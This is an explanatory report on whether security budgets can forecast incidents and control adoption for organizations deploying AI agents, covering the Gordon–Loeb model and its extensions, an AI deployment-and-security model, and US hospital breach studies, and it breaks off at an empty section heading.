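# Using organizational spending patterns to forecast whether AI deployment risks will be controlled

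## What is being forecast, and which spending figures are used

Organizational spending on security and safety is the money that a company or public body spends to prevent attacks, accidents and misuse, or to limit the damage they do. If companies that spend heavily go on to have fewer incidents, or install their safeguards sooner, then outsiders could use budgets to help forecast whether risks will be controlled. Most research on whether spending predicts these outcomes comes from cybersecurity, particularly security economics, a field that *Security Economics Knowledge Guide* (Moore, 2024) dates to 2001. The same question now arises for companies that deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions in software on their own, using access that a person or company has granted. For example, one agent may answer customers and issue refunds, while another writes and runs code.

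### Two forecasts

A forecaster could ask whether incidents will occur or whether controls will be in place by a given date. A control is a specific safeguard, such as two-factor login, a limit on what an account can reach, or a log of what the account did. For a particular company, the incident question might be "Will one of its AI agents disclose customer records in 2027?" and the control question might be "Will the company log the actions of at least 90 percent of its AI agents by December 31, 2027?"

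The company's managers largely decide whether the logs exist, but whether records leak also depends on attackers, third-party software, and luck. Spending is therefore more directly related to whether a control will be in place than to whether a leak will occur, though a company can still buy a logging system and connect it to only half its agents.

The control forecast is an input to the incident forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that the logs and access limits will be in place, and thinks the chance of a leak is 10 percent with them and 25 percent without. The overall chance of a leak is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 25 = 16 percent. The 10 and 25 percent figures are the hardest to find, and they have to come from comparable companies.

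An incident rate is the number of incidents per organization, or per system, in a stated period and under a stated definition. The rate depends heavily on the definition. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), official statistics from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 43 percent of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, 19 percent had been victims of a cyber crime, and 3 percent had been victims of a cyber crime other than phishing (messages that trick staff into giving something away).

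Definitions from cybersecurity may also leave out much of what can go wrong with agents. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues count any attack that a firm had to handle, including failed attempts, but only if the attacker was malicious. An agent that deletes a database by mistake would not count. There is also no good overall record of cyber incidents. According to *Counting the costs* (2025), a report on cybersecurity metrics by the Atlantic Council, a think tank, policymakers still cannot tell how much harm incidents cause or whether things are getting better.

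Control adoption is the share of organizations, or of systems, that use a given control, and the two shares can differ widely. DSIT found that 47 percent of UK businesses had two-factor login, but that figure doesn't show how many of their accounts it protects. Adoption figures also depend on what counts as adoption. About 24 percent of businesses reported having controls in all five areas covered by the government's Cyber Essentials scheme, but only 5 percent held its certificate. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, concludes that how an organization implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control at all, so a yes-or-no measure may miss the more important factor.

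Exposure is how much an organization has that can be attacked or can fail, and how attractive it is to attackers. For a company that uses AI agents, it includes the number of agents, the systems they can change, and whether strangers can send them text. An organization's size is a rough measure of its exposure. In the UK survey, 69 percent of large businesses reported a breach or attack, compared with 42 percent of those with fewer than ten employees, probably because large businesses are more exposed rather than less careful.

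### Measures of spending

Total spending is the simplest measure, but it mostly tracks company size. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports figures from IANS, a security research and advisory firm, showing that annual security budgets range from about $1 million at companies with revenue of $100 million or less to more than $30 million at companies with revenue above $10 billion. At those two boundaries, the smaller company spends about 1 percent of its revenue on security and the larger about 0.3 percent, so the larger company spends more in total but less as a share of revenue.

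A budget share is spending on security or safety divided by some larger total, and it means little until one knows which total. IANS and Artico Search's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) shows that different measures of spending can move in different directions. Among the 587 chief security officers surveyed, the average security budget grew by 4 percent in 2025, while security's share of IT spending fell from 11.9 to 10.9 percent and its share of revenue stayed at 0.69 percent. IANS and Artico Search attribute the fall to a rebound in IT spending, driven by AI and cloud computing. For a single company to show both that fall and the 4 percent growth, its IT budget would have to grow by about 14 percent (1.04 × 11.9 / 10.9 ≈ 1.14).

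The surveys also use different samples, so whether a company's spending looks high or low may depend on the benchmark. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports that RH-ISAC, an information-sharing group for retail and hospitality companies, found security made up 5.8 percent of the IT budget in 2025, about half the IANS figure. The consultancy BCG put growth in overall cyber spending that year at 12 percent, three times the IANS average.

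Two other ratios seem more relevant to AI deployment: the share of the security budget that goes to AI, and security spending per unit of AI deployed, such as per agent. The table shows both for a hypothetical company that goes from 100 agents to 1,000 in a year.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total security budget | $10 million | $12 million |
| Security as a share of the IT budget | 10% of $100 million | 8% of $150 million |
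| Share of the security budget spent on securing agents | 2% ($200,000) | 5% ($600,000) |
| Agents in use | 100 | 1,000 |
| Spending on securing agents, per agent | $2,000 | $600 |

The company could truthfully announce that it had raised its security budget by a fifth and tripled its spending on securing agents, even though it was spending 70 percent less on securing each one.

The critic's figure is closer to measuring exposure, but it is also flawed. A logging system costs a lot to set up but little to extend to each additional agent, so a well-managed organization's spending per agent would fall somewhat as it adds agents. The ratio also gives an agent that reads a calendar the same weight as one that can move money.

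The share spent on AI has a different problem. In a security budget, "AI" can mean at least three things: protecting the company's own AI systems, defending against attackers who use AI, and buying security tools that run on AI. Only spending on the first bears directly on whether the company's agents will be safe. In the IANS survey that Jones describes, spending on AI included automating the security team's work. McKinsey's *AI agents raise cybersecurity stakes* projects the share of security budgets "spent on agentic solutions", which could include both agents that do security work and security for agents.

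The mix of security spending can change while the total hardly moves. IANS and Artico Search put staff at 39 percent of the average security budget in 2025 and software at 29 percent. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that software had reached 35 percent a year later, although the median budget had not grown. This shift may affect control adoption. Steve Martano, a partner at the recruitment firm Artico Search, said that security chiefs get money for tools but not for staff, so their teams cannot use the tools fully.

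The date of the spending also matters, because an annual total can combine proactive spending, which comes before an organization's first incident, with reactive spending, which comes in response to one. If the invented company spent $400,000 of its $600,000 for year 2 after an agent leaked customer data, its proactive spending that year was $200 per agent.

### Why spending and incidents rise together

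Surveys often suggest that companies that spend more on security report more incidents. BetaNews' *Cybersecurity budgets increase but so do incidents* summarizes a 2025 survey for the security firm Optiv, in which about 56 percent of respondents said their organization's security budget was going up (71 percent of the 79 percent whose budgets were changing) and 66 percent said incidents had increased. Optiv's chief revenue officer called this "a concerning trend", but the percentages do not show whether the companies with rising budgets were the ones with rising incidents. Testing whether spending predicts or affects incidents requires dated records of both from the same companies.

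Even with such data the correlation is often positive, as Moore notes, and there are three ordinary reasons for it.

One problem is reverse causality, where incidents cause spending. DSIT found that 61 percent of UK businesses took some action to prevent a repeat after a breach or attack. Some of these actions cost little, since the most common was a change in people or training. Still, if a company is attacked in March, buys new software in May, and reports the year's budget and incidents in a December survey, it will appear as a heavy spender with an incident.

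Exposure has a similar effect, even without a prior incident. Banks buy good controls because criminals target them. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* cites financial firms as an example of organizations that invest in the best controls and still suffer many attacks.

Reported incident rates also depend on detection. DSIT acknowledges in its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* that organizations can report only the breaches they have noticed. For example, a company might suffer ten intrusions in a year and notice three. If it then buys monitoring software that stops some intrusions and exposes most of the others, it might suffer six the next year and notice five. Its reported rate would rise by two-thirds even though its true rate fell by 40 percent. This distortion could be large for AI agents, because a company that doesn't log what its agents do will have few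 agent incidents to report.

In *SoK*, a survey of research on measuring cyber risk, Woods and Böhme show how simple statistics of this kind make higher security spending, and even installing software updates, seem to cause compromises. Once researchers account for threat and exposure, indicators of security do help explain who gets compromised, especially when a study combines several. Moore adds that nobody can observe a company's level of security directly. Researchers infer it from signs such as the controls in use or the network ports left open to the internet. A budget is even less direct evidence, because the money must first be turned into working controls.

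### Predicting is different from causing

None of this makes the correlation useless to a forecaster. Consider 200 invented companies, half of them with high exposure and half with low.

| | Heavy spenders | Light spenders |
|---|---|---|
| High exposure | 80 companies, 24 with incidents (30%) | 20 companies, 8 with incidents (40%) |
| Low exposure | 20 companies, 1 with an incident (5%) | 80 companies, 8 with incidents (10%) |
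| All | 100 companies, 25 with incidents (25%) | 100 companies, 16 with incidents (16%) |

In this example, spending reduces incidents at both levels of exposure, but heavy spenders still have more incidents overall because most of them are companies with a lot to attack. A forecaster who knows only that a company spends heavily should forecast 25 percent, which will be right on average. But a manager who cuts the budget because this correlation seems to show that spending does harm will increase incidents.

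The forecaster's rule fails, however, when spending changes for a reason unrelated to exposure. If a new law forced the 100 light spenders to spend heavily, the rule would raise their forecast incident rate from 16 to 25 percent. Their actual rate would fall to 10 percent, because incidents would occur at 30 percent of the 20 highly exposed companies (6) and 5 percent of the other 80 (4). So it helps to know why a company's budget rose before treating the rise as evidence.

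To estimate the effect itself, researchers would ideally assign spending at random. Where they cannot, they look for an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts spending or controls but affects incidents only through them. For example, a government might give free devices for two-factor login to companies chosen by lottery. Suppose 70 percent of winners then use two-factor login, against 40 percent of losers, and 17 percent of winners have an incident, against 20 percent of losers. The lottery raised adoption by 30 percentage points and lowered the incident rate by 3. Dividing 3 by 30 gives a reduction of 10 percentage points in the chance of an incident among companies that adopted two-factor login because they won. Because the winners were chosen at random, past attacks and exposure cannot explain the difference.

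The method works only if the instrument changes what companies do, is as good as random, and affects incidents only through that change. If every lottery winner also got a visit from a security adviser, the 3 points might be due to the adviser. Real instruments rarely meet these conditions as well as a lottery does. Gandal and colleagues used Israeli firms' answers about whether they had implemented a government directive as their instrument. The link between precautions and incidents was positive in the plain regression but negative when they used the instrument.

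These distinctions matter now for AI agents because companies are giving them access before anyone has a long record of the results, and budget figures are much quicker to collect than incident rates. SecurityInfoWatch's *Agentic AI Threats Surge Ahead of Security Spending, New Research Finds* (2026) reports a survey finding that enterprises give about 6 percent of their security budgets to risks from agents. The survey was by Arkose Labs, a company that sells defenses against such risks. Among UK businesses that use, are adopting or are considering AI, DSIT found that 24 percent have security practices for managing its risks. The 6 percent is a share of the budget and doesn't show how many agents the money has to cover. The 24 percent measures adoption of controls, loosely defined, and includes companies that have not yet deployed any AI. Neither figure is paired with data on later incidents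 at the same companies, which a forecaster would need to judge whether 6 percent is too little.

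## The Gordon–Loeb model of security spending, and its extension to AI

Whether 6 percent of a security budget is too little to spend on AI agents depends on how much a company should spend, and economists have a standard model for calculating that. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models a firm that weighs each extra dollar of security against the loss it prevents. Its best-known result is that, for two broad families of cases, the firm should spend less than about 37 percent of the loss it expects. A forecaster can also use the model to calculate how spending and breaches would vary across firms if every firm chose its budget sensibly. The calculation shows that a low budget can go with almost any level of risk.

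### The 2002 model

In the Gordon–Loeb model, a firm holds something worth protecting, such as a customer list. Let t be the probability that someone attacks it during a given period, and m the money the firm loses if the attack succeeds. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no further protection. Gordon and Loeb assume the firm cannot control t and include it in the potential loss, L = t × m. The expected loss without further spending is vL.

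The firm chooses z, the amount it spends on additional security. S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending, and it has to satisfy three assumptions:

- If v is zero, S is zero whatever the firm spends.
- If z is zero, S equals v.
- Each extra dollar lowers S, but by less than the dollar before it. Enough money brings S as close to zero as the firm likes, though never all the way.

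Under the third assumption, even the first dollar improves security, so there is no entry cost. Gordon and Loeb defend this by treating z as an addition to the firm's existing protection, since an IT department can always spend another hour on security. They also assume a single period, a single threat, and a firm that cares only about average outcomes, so that a certain loss of $50,000 is as bad as a one-in-ten chance of losing $500,000. They exclude catastrophic losses, for which that indifference would be unrealistic.

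Spending z lowers the expected loss from vL to S(z, v)L, so the net benefit is

[v − S(z, v)]L − z.

The firm should keep spending as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. If S′ is the change in S per extra dollar, which is negative, the best z satisfies

−S′ × L = 1.

If even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, the firm should spend nothing.

Getting a budget out of this condition requires a formula for S. The first family that Gordon and Loeb use, Class I, is S = v/(kz + 1)^b, where k (above 0) and b (at least 1) measure how much protection a dollar buys. In the simplest case b is 1, so S = v/(kz + 1), and 1/k is the amount of spending that halves the breach probability. The condition for the best z becomes vkL/(kz + 1)² = 1, which gives

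z = (√(vkL) − 1)/k.

Suppose that an attack is certain (t = 1), v = 0.5, L = $10 million and k = 0.00001 per dollar, so that the first $100,000 of spending halves the breach probability. Then vkL = 50, its square root is about 7.07, and the firm should spend 6.07 × $100,000, or about $607,000. That is 12 percent of its $5 million expected loss. This spending cuts the breach probability from 50 percent to 0.5/7.07, or about 7 percent, and the expected loss to $707,000. Security and breaches together then cost the firm $1.31 million on average, compared with $5 million if it spent nothing.

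Class II is S = v^(kz + 1). With the same k, each further $100,000 multiplies the breach probability by v. This halves the probability when v is 0.5 but reduces it by only a twentieth when v is 0.95, so very vulnerable information is very expensive to protect. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a plan to sell a business unit, which can leak from so many people that monitoring them all costs too much. With the same k and a potential loss of $400,000, they find that the firm should spend nothing if v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7.

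For the $10 million example, the Class II formula gives spending of about $512,000 and a breach probability of 1.4 percent. The two budgets differ by less than $100,000, but the Class I firm has five times the risk. Neither formula comes from data, and Willemson points out in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that there is no reason to think either family describes how vulnerability falls with spending in any real case.

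### The 37 percent ceiling

For both classes, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best spending is always below 1/e, or about 36.8 percent, of the expected loss. In Class I, the exact ceiling is (b/(b + 1))^(b + 1), which is 25 percent when b is 1, about 30 percent when b is 2, and approaches 1/e as b grows. The 12 percent in the example is therefore about half of the 25 percent ceiling, which a firm reaches only when vkL is 4.

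Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, found a more general condition for the 1/e limit. The limit holds whenever spending never increases the risk and S is log-convex in spending, which means that the share of the remaining risk removed by each extra dollar never grows. Log-convexity is plausible if safeguards work independently and the firm first buys those that reduce risk most per dollar. For example, the first safeguard might stop half of all attacks, and the second, at the same price, a third of the rest.

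The proof starts at the best z, where the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss and so removes a fraction 1/(SL) of the remaining risk. By log-convexity, every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. Let u = z/(SL), the ratio of spending to the remaining expected loss. Together, the z dollars divided the risk by at least e^u, so SL is at most vL × e^(−u). Since z = u × SL, z is at most vL × u × e^(−u). The largest value of u × e^(−u) is 1/e, at u = 1, so z can't exceed vL/e.

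Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every S that meets their three assumptions. Willemson showed that it doesn't, using S = v(1 − z/B)^n, where B is the cost of complete protection. Here each dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the one before, until spending reaches B and no risk remains. A firm retiring an insecure login system is in roughly this position, because it can switch the system off once it has moved the last few users. If v = 0.5, L = $10 million, B = $5 million and n is only slightly above 2, a firm should spend about $2.5 million, half of its expected loss.

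This S reaches zero, which the third assumption forbids, so Willemson replaces the far end of the curve with a tail that never reaches zero. This doesn't change the best z. The 50 percent limit in these examples comes from a technical requirement that the second derivative of S be continuous, and Willemson sees no good reason for it. Without that requirement, n can approach 1, the curve becomes almost a straight line, and the best spending can approach 100 percent of the expected loss. For example, if complete protection costs $4.9 million and the expected loss is $5 million, the firm should buy nearly complete protection.

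So 37 percent is a ceiling under particular assumptions, not a target. If the firm in the worked example spent 37 percent of its expected loss, or $1.84 million, it would cut its breach probability to 2.6 percent but end up $783,000 worse off than if it spent $607,000.

A published budget is also hard to compare with the ceiling, because it includes the upkeep of existing protection, while z covers only additional spending. Fixed costs make the comparison harder still. Gordon and Loeb note that an unavoidable setup cost of F raises the best total spending, as a share of expected loss, by F/vL, so a $500,000 logging system would add 10 percentage points in the example.

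### What a low budget can mean

With the simplest Class I formula, one can calculate both the budget of a firm that spends optimally and its overall chance of a breach (the probability that an attack happens and succeeds):

spending = (√(vktm) − 1)/k

breach probability = √(tv/(km))

These hold as long as spending is above zero. More frequent attacks (t) or greater vulnerability (v) raise both spending and breaches. A larger loss per breach (m) raises spending but lowers the breach probability. So heavy spenders will have more breaches if firms differ mainly in how often criminals attack them, as in the earlier example of 200 companies, and fewer if firms differ mainly in what a breach would cost them.

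More effective safeguards (a higher k) always lower the breach probability, but they can raise or lower the optimal budget. Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard (2021), in *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies*, argue that more productive tools, such as software that detects unusual behavior, could reduce it. In the worked example, doubling the protection each dollar buys would cut the optimal budget from $607,000 to $450,000 and the breach probability from 7 to 5 percent. With this formula, however, better tools reduce the budget only when vkL is above 4. Below that, safeguards are so weak relative to the loss at stake that an improvement makes it worth buying more of them.

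A firm may also spend little because other people bear most of the loss. If the firm in the example pays a quarter of the $10 million and its customers pay the rest, it will act as if L were $2.5 million. It will spend about $254,000, and the breach probability will be about 14 percent. It spends $354,000 less on security than it would if it bore the whole loss, and the total expected loss is $707,000 higher. Its customers bear three-quarters of that increase.

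Gordon and Loeb left such effects for later work, and Lelarge studies them for firms connected in a network. A firm that protects itself also protects the firms it might have infected, but it doesn't receive that benefit, so firms invest less than would be best for the group. How one firm's spending affects another's depends on how well the safeguard blocks infection. If it blocks infection completely, each new adopter makes the network safer and leaves the remaining firms with less reason to buy it. If it blocks infection only partly, each new adopter can at first give the remaining firms more reason to buy it. Adoption may then stay near zero until it reaches a critical mass, which makes future adoption hard to forecast from past growth.

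The table shows four invented firms, each certain to be attacked and each with $10 million at stake. Each firm spends its optimal amount, about $250,000.

| Reason for the low budget | Breach probability before spending | Spending that halves it | Share of loss the firm bears | Best spending | Breach probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very effective safeguards | 50% | $14,000 | All | $251,000 | 2.6% |
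| Low vulnerability to begin with | 12.5% | $100,000 | All | $254,000 | 3.5% |
| Others bear most of the loss | 50% | $100,000 | A quarter | $254,000 | 14% |
| Ineffective safeguards | 50% | $4.5 million | All | $243,000 | 47% |

An outsider who knew only the budgets could not tell these firms apart, even though one is 18 times as likely to have a breach as another. The outsider would also need to know what the money buys, how vulnerable each firm was before spending it, and who pays when something goes wrong. US hospitals with similar spending have had different results.

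Firms may also spend on security to satisfy customers or regulators. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI’s New Rating System*, adapt the model to a system planned by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry that will rate companies' security from three to five stars. In their version, a company gains customers only when its spending crosses the threshold for the next rating, so spending rises in jumps. In their simulations, large subsidies for reaching three stars can weaken the incentive to reach four, so that companies stop at three. For these companies, the rating threshold may predict which controls they will adopt better than the expected loss does.

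### Attackers who respond, and attacks that cluster

The original model has a fixed probability of attack, but real attackers look for targets that are worth the effort. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, add an attacker who gains G from a breach, pays c for each attempt, and chooses how many attempts to make. The attacker makes no attempts when s, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is at or below 1 − e^(−c/G). The defender can therefore buy enough security to make attacking unprofitable, and Ebel and Mitra call the cost of doing so the price of deterrence.

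One of their examples uses the Class II formula with k set to 0.0001 per dollar. The defender's loss and the attacker's gain are both $100,000, and each attempt costs $10,000. The attacker gives up once s falls to about 9.5 percent. A defender with an initial vulnerability of 50 percent can reach that level by spending about $24,000. At 79 percent, the defender needs about $90,000, which is still worth spending because an undefended firm would expect to lose about $94,000. At 81 percent, the defender would need more than $100,000, and the best choice is to spend nothing.

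For the 79 percent firm and one certain attack, the original model puts the best spending at about $26,000. With an attacker who responds, the best budget can therefore be several times larger and approach the whole potential loss. It can also drop from $90,000 to zero between two firms that are almost equally vulnerable. In other examples, the best budget is somewhere in between, and the attacker keeps attacking.

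Deterrence costs more when attacks are cheaper. If an attempt cost $1,000 instead of $10,000, the 50 percent firm would have to cut s to 1 percent to deter attackers, which would cost about $57,000. A budget that was large enough last year may therefore be too small this year, even if the firm hasn't changed.

Attacks also tend to come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a flaw in widely used software. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models this by having each attack temporarily raise the rate of further attacks, and it lets the firm adjust its spending continuously. The main example has about 60 attacks a year, a vulnerability of 65 percent and an average loss of $10,000 per breach. Security loses value at a rate of 20 percent a year as it becomes outdated. The firm expects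 to lose about $395,000 over the year with no new spending, and about $142,000 with the best spending policy.

In this model, a firm's best policy is to spend more after an attack, even a failed one, because more attacks are likely to follow. Reverse causality, where attacks cause spending, can therefore occur at well-managed firms. The spending that followed attacks at Israeli firms and among US ransomware victims may have been partly in anticipation of further attacks.

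The gain from reacting is modest. For a firm that starts with almost no added security, Callegaro and colleagues find that the best policy yields up to 15 percent more net benefit than the best constant rate of spending. Most of that gain doesn't depend on modeling the bursts, because a firm that ignores clustering but plans its spending over the year using the average attack rate comes within 1 percent of the best result. A firm that plans for 27 attacks a year instead of about 60 does 8 to 11 percent worse if it starts with no added security. Getting the average attack rate right therefore matters more for budgeting than modeling the timing of attacks.

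### Choosing AI deployment and security together

The models above take the firm's initial vulnerability and potential loss as given. A company that deploys AI agents partly chooses both when it decides how many agents to deploy and how much access to give them. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that simultaneously chooses how much AI to deploy and how much to spend on securing it.

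The letters here are separate from those above. The firm chooses α, the amount of AI it deploys, and d, its security spending. It takes three things as given: θ, the capability of the AI; λ, how severe the loss from a breach would be; and μ, how ready the firm is to benefit from AI, for example because it has redesigned its work processes. All five are in abstract units rather than dollars or numbers of agents. The firm's profit is

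(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d.

The first term is the value of the AI, and the second is the growing cost of fitting more of it into the organization. The third is the expected loss, which is the probability of a breach, α/(α + d), multiplied by the damage, λαθ. More deployment raises both the probability and the damage.

For a given α, the firm chooses d to make the expected loss plus the security bill as small as possible. The next unit of spending should prevent exactly one unit of loss, so λθα²/(α + d)² = 1. This gives α + d = α√(λθ), and security spending per unit deployed is

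d/α = √(λθ) − 1.

This applies when λθ is above 1. Otherwise, the firm spends nothing on securing its AI. Putting the result back into the breach probability gives 1/√(λθ), so the expected loss per unit is λθ/√(λθ) = √(λθ). Each unit of AI therefore costs √(λθ) in losses and √(λθ) − 1 in security, and profit becomes (θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))α − α²/2. The best level of deployment is

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

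The security half of this model uses the simplest Class I formula. The probability α/(α + d) equals 1/(1 + d/α), which is v/(kz + 1) with v = 1, k = 1/α and z = d. The 25 percent ceiling therefore applies here too, so the firm never spends more on security than a quarter of the loss it would expect from its AI without any.

Now suppose λ is 4 and the AI's capability rises from 1 to 2.25. The table gives the results for two levels of readiness.

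| | θ = 1 | θ = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending per unit deployed | 1 | 2 |
| Breach probability | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Expected loss per unit deployed | 2 | 3 |
| Deployment if μ = 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total security spending if μ = 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total expected loss if μ = 3 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Deployment if μ = 4 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Total security spending if μ = 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Total expected loss if μ = 4 | 4 | 3.75 |

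When μ is 3, the AI becomes more than twice as capable, but the firm deploys a quarter as much of it. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. It occurs when λ is above 1 and θ is below λ, because the security burden of each unit then grows faster than its value. Once θ passes λ, deployment rises again.

Choi requires λ to be less than μ + 1 so that deployment never reaches zero. The case with μ = 3 just misses this condition because λ equals μ + 1, and deployment would reach zero at θ = 4. The formulas still give valid answers at θ = 1 and θ = 2.25. With μ = 4, the condition holds, the per-unit figures are the same, and deployment falls from 2 to 1.25.

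The two cases differ most in total security spending, which halves in one and rises by a quarter in the other, while spending per unit doubles in both. A firm's AI security budget could therefore fall because the firm is carefully scaling back its use of AI, or rise because its AI carries more risk per unit. Spending per unit is more informative to a forecaster. In this model, it should rise as agents become more capable, unless the firm limits the damage they can do. The invented company in the previous section cut its spending per agent from $2,000 to $600. If its agents also became more capable and gained wider access that year, the whole drop would have to be explained by economies of scale, which Choi's formula doesn't include.

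The paradox depends on the assumption that more capable AI gets wider access to data and systems. Choi presents this as a description of firms whose controls have fallen behind, not as a law, and notes that no existing dataset records how much access companies give AI as its capability grows. If the firm with μ = 3 upgrades its AI but keeps its access at the old level, damage per unit stays at 4, security spending per unit stays at 1, and deployment rises from 1 to 2.25 instead of falling to 0.25. The direction of the forecast therefore depends on whether access grows with capability, which an outsider might be able to learn from a company's access policies.

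Choi also separates security spending from containment, meaning limits on access and divisions between systems that keep a breach small. Spending on monitoring and response lowers the probability of a breach, while containment lowers λ and usually takes years to build. Suppose the firm with μ = 3 and θ = 2.25 had better containment, so that λ was 1 instead of 4. It would increase deployment from 0.25 to 3.25 units, cut spending per unit from 2 to 0.5, and accept a rise in breach probability from 1/3 to 2/3. Its expected loss per unit would halve, from 3 to 1.5. Someone who only counted breaches would conclude that its security had got worse, so the damage per incident matters as much as the incident rate when comparing firms like these.

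In this model, unlike the 2002 one, a firm that doesn't bear outsiders' losses can spend more on security in total than it would if it paid for all the harm. For example, the firm with μ = 4 and θ = 1 deploys 2 units and spends 1 on securing each. If a breach cost outsiders as much as it costs the firm, and the firm had to bear both losses, it would deploy about 0.34 units and spend about 1.83 on each, so its total security spending would fall from 2 to about 0.63. Underinvestment therefore shows up in spending per unit rather than in the total budget. By Choi's formula, a regulator who could limit deployment but not improve this firm's security would do best to allow no deployment.

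To compare industries, Choi sets λ in proportion to average breach costs, which gives 0.71 for retail and 2 for health care. With θ and μ both at 2, a retailer spends about 0.19 per unit of AI and a health care firm spends 1. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they suggest that the same spending per agent could be generous in one industry and inadequate in another.

The theory makes a testable prediction that as AI improves, firms with high potential losses and weak access controls will expand deployment more slowly than other firms, or cut it back. If such firms steadily increase deployment, the paradox doesn't describe them. Competition could lead them to do so. Choi leaves it out of the main model but notes that it could push firms to adopt more capable AI even when this lowers their value. If the firm with μ = 3 kept its deployment at 1 to match its rivals, its expected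 loss would rise from 2 to 3 instead of falling to 0.75, and it would lose money on its AI even after doubling its security budget.

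## US hospitals: similar spending, different results

Hospitals are the best-studied case because US researchers can get records of both their security purchases and their breaches. Federal rules require health care organizations to report any breach of patient data that affects more than 500 people, and the Department of Health and Human Services publishes the reports. Bohn and Schiereck (2022), in *Regulation of data breach publication*, say these rules made a comprehensive study of the sector possible. The federal list begins in October 2009, so for earlier years researchers use a list of publicly announced breaches that the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit, began in 2005.

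The purchase records come from HIMSS, a health technology association that surveyed thousands of hospitals about the systems they used. The data show which security technologies a hospital had, such as firewalls or encryption, but not what it paid for them, so most "investment" figures in this research are counts of technologies. Hospitals themselves may not know how much they spend. Chief Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that 23 percent of respondents to a HIMSS survey lacked good information on their own security budgets.

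The dollar figures researchers do have again mostly reflect hospital size. *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* compares 205 yearly records from hospitals that had a breach with 2,405 from hospitals that never did. The breached hospitals spent three times as much on IT capital, $32.4 million against $10.8 million. But they also had 2.7 times the total assets, so IT capital came to 4.7 percent of their assets, against 4.3 percent for the other hospitals.

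### Spending before and after a breach

In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) studied whether it matters when an organization buys its controls. They followed 2,386 health care organizations from 2005 to 2009 and separated proactive from reactive investment.

They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how quickly failures occur. The hazard is the rate at which organizations that are still at risk have a breach at time t. In the model it equals

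h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx),

where h₀(t) is the hazard with no investment, x is the amount invested, and β is the effect to be estimated. Each extra unit of investment multiplies the hazard by e^β, the hazard ratio. A ratio below 1 means fewer breaches.

The main analysis counts controls, but an appendix converts them into dollars, using vendors' prices per user over three years.

| Control | License and maintenance, per user |
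|---|---|
| Intrusion detection | $354.50 |
| Firewall | $118.00 |
| User authentication | $108.40 |
| Antivirus software | $90.00 |
| Spam filter | $73.50 |
| Encryption | $24.00 |

Hospitals with the same number of controls can pay very different amounts for them. At these prices, antivirus software, encryption and a spam filter together cost about $188 per user, while the other three controls cost about $581.

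Kwon and Johnson multiplied the prices by each organization's size and ran the model again. The hazard ratio was 0.960 for each unit of proactive investment, a 4 percent reduction. For reactive investment it was 0.998, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Ten units of proactive investment would therefore cut the hazard by about a third (0.960¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). The appendix doesn't give the dollar value of a unit, so readers can't calculate a return per dollar. The amounts are also estimated from price lists, not taken from actual budgets.

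Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a seminar summary of the article, adds that proactive investment was associated with smaller breaches and lower notification costs. It notes that earlier research had favored waiting, on the grounds that firms unsure of the threat will overinvest. In *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson (2013) disagrees and urges hospitals to stop "chasing the past". His advice is compatible with the previous section's model of clustered attacks, in which most of the gain comes from planning ahead.

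However, reactive spending could be just as effective as proactive spending and still look worse, because only organizations that have already had a breach can make reactive investments, and those organizations are probably more exposed than the rest. Kwon and Johnson control for size and teaching status and correct for self-selection, but these steps may not capture everything that attracts attackers. This possible bias matters less to a forecaster than to a manager, because a purchase that follows a breach is still a warning sign even if the purchase helps.

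In *The Changing Tides of Investments and Strategies*, Li, Yoo and Kettinger (2019) related hospitals' investments and breaches in each year to those of earlier years. They found that hospitals adjusted their investment after breaches and also moved toward the industry norm over time. Hospitals that invested more than the norm were less likely to have a breach. A hospital's investment relative to its peers may therefore be more useful for forecasting than its total investment, though an old figure will mislead if the hospital has since moved back toward the average.

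Legal pressure to invest weakened the link between proactive investment and lower hazard in Kwon and Johnson's data. Where a law applied, the hazard ratio per unit of proactive investment rose from 0.960 to 0.991 (e^(−0.041 + 0.032)), so most of the association disappeared. This is not an argument against regulation, because the law itself was associated with a much lower hazard, at least among organizations that invested little. But when everyone has to buy a control, the purchase no longer distinguishes careful organizations from careless ones. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), an earlier study of 243 hospitals, found that compliance with regulations had no effect on actual security among hospitals with mature security operations.

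### Buying controls and putting them to use

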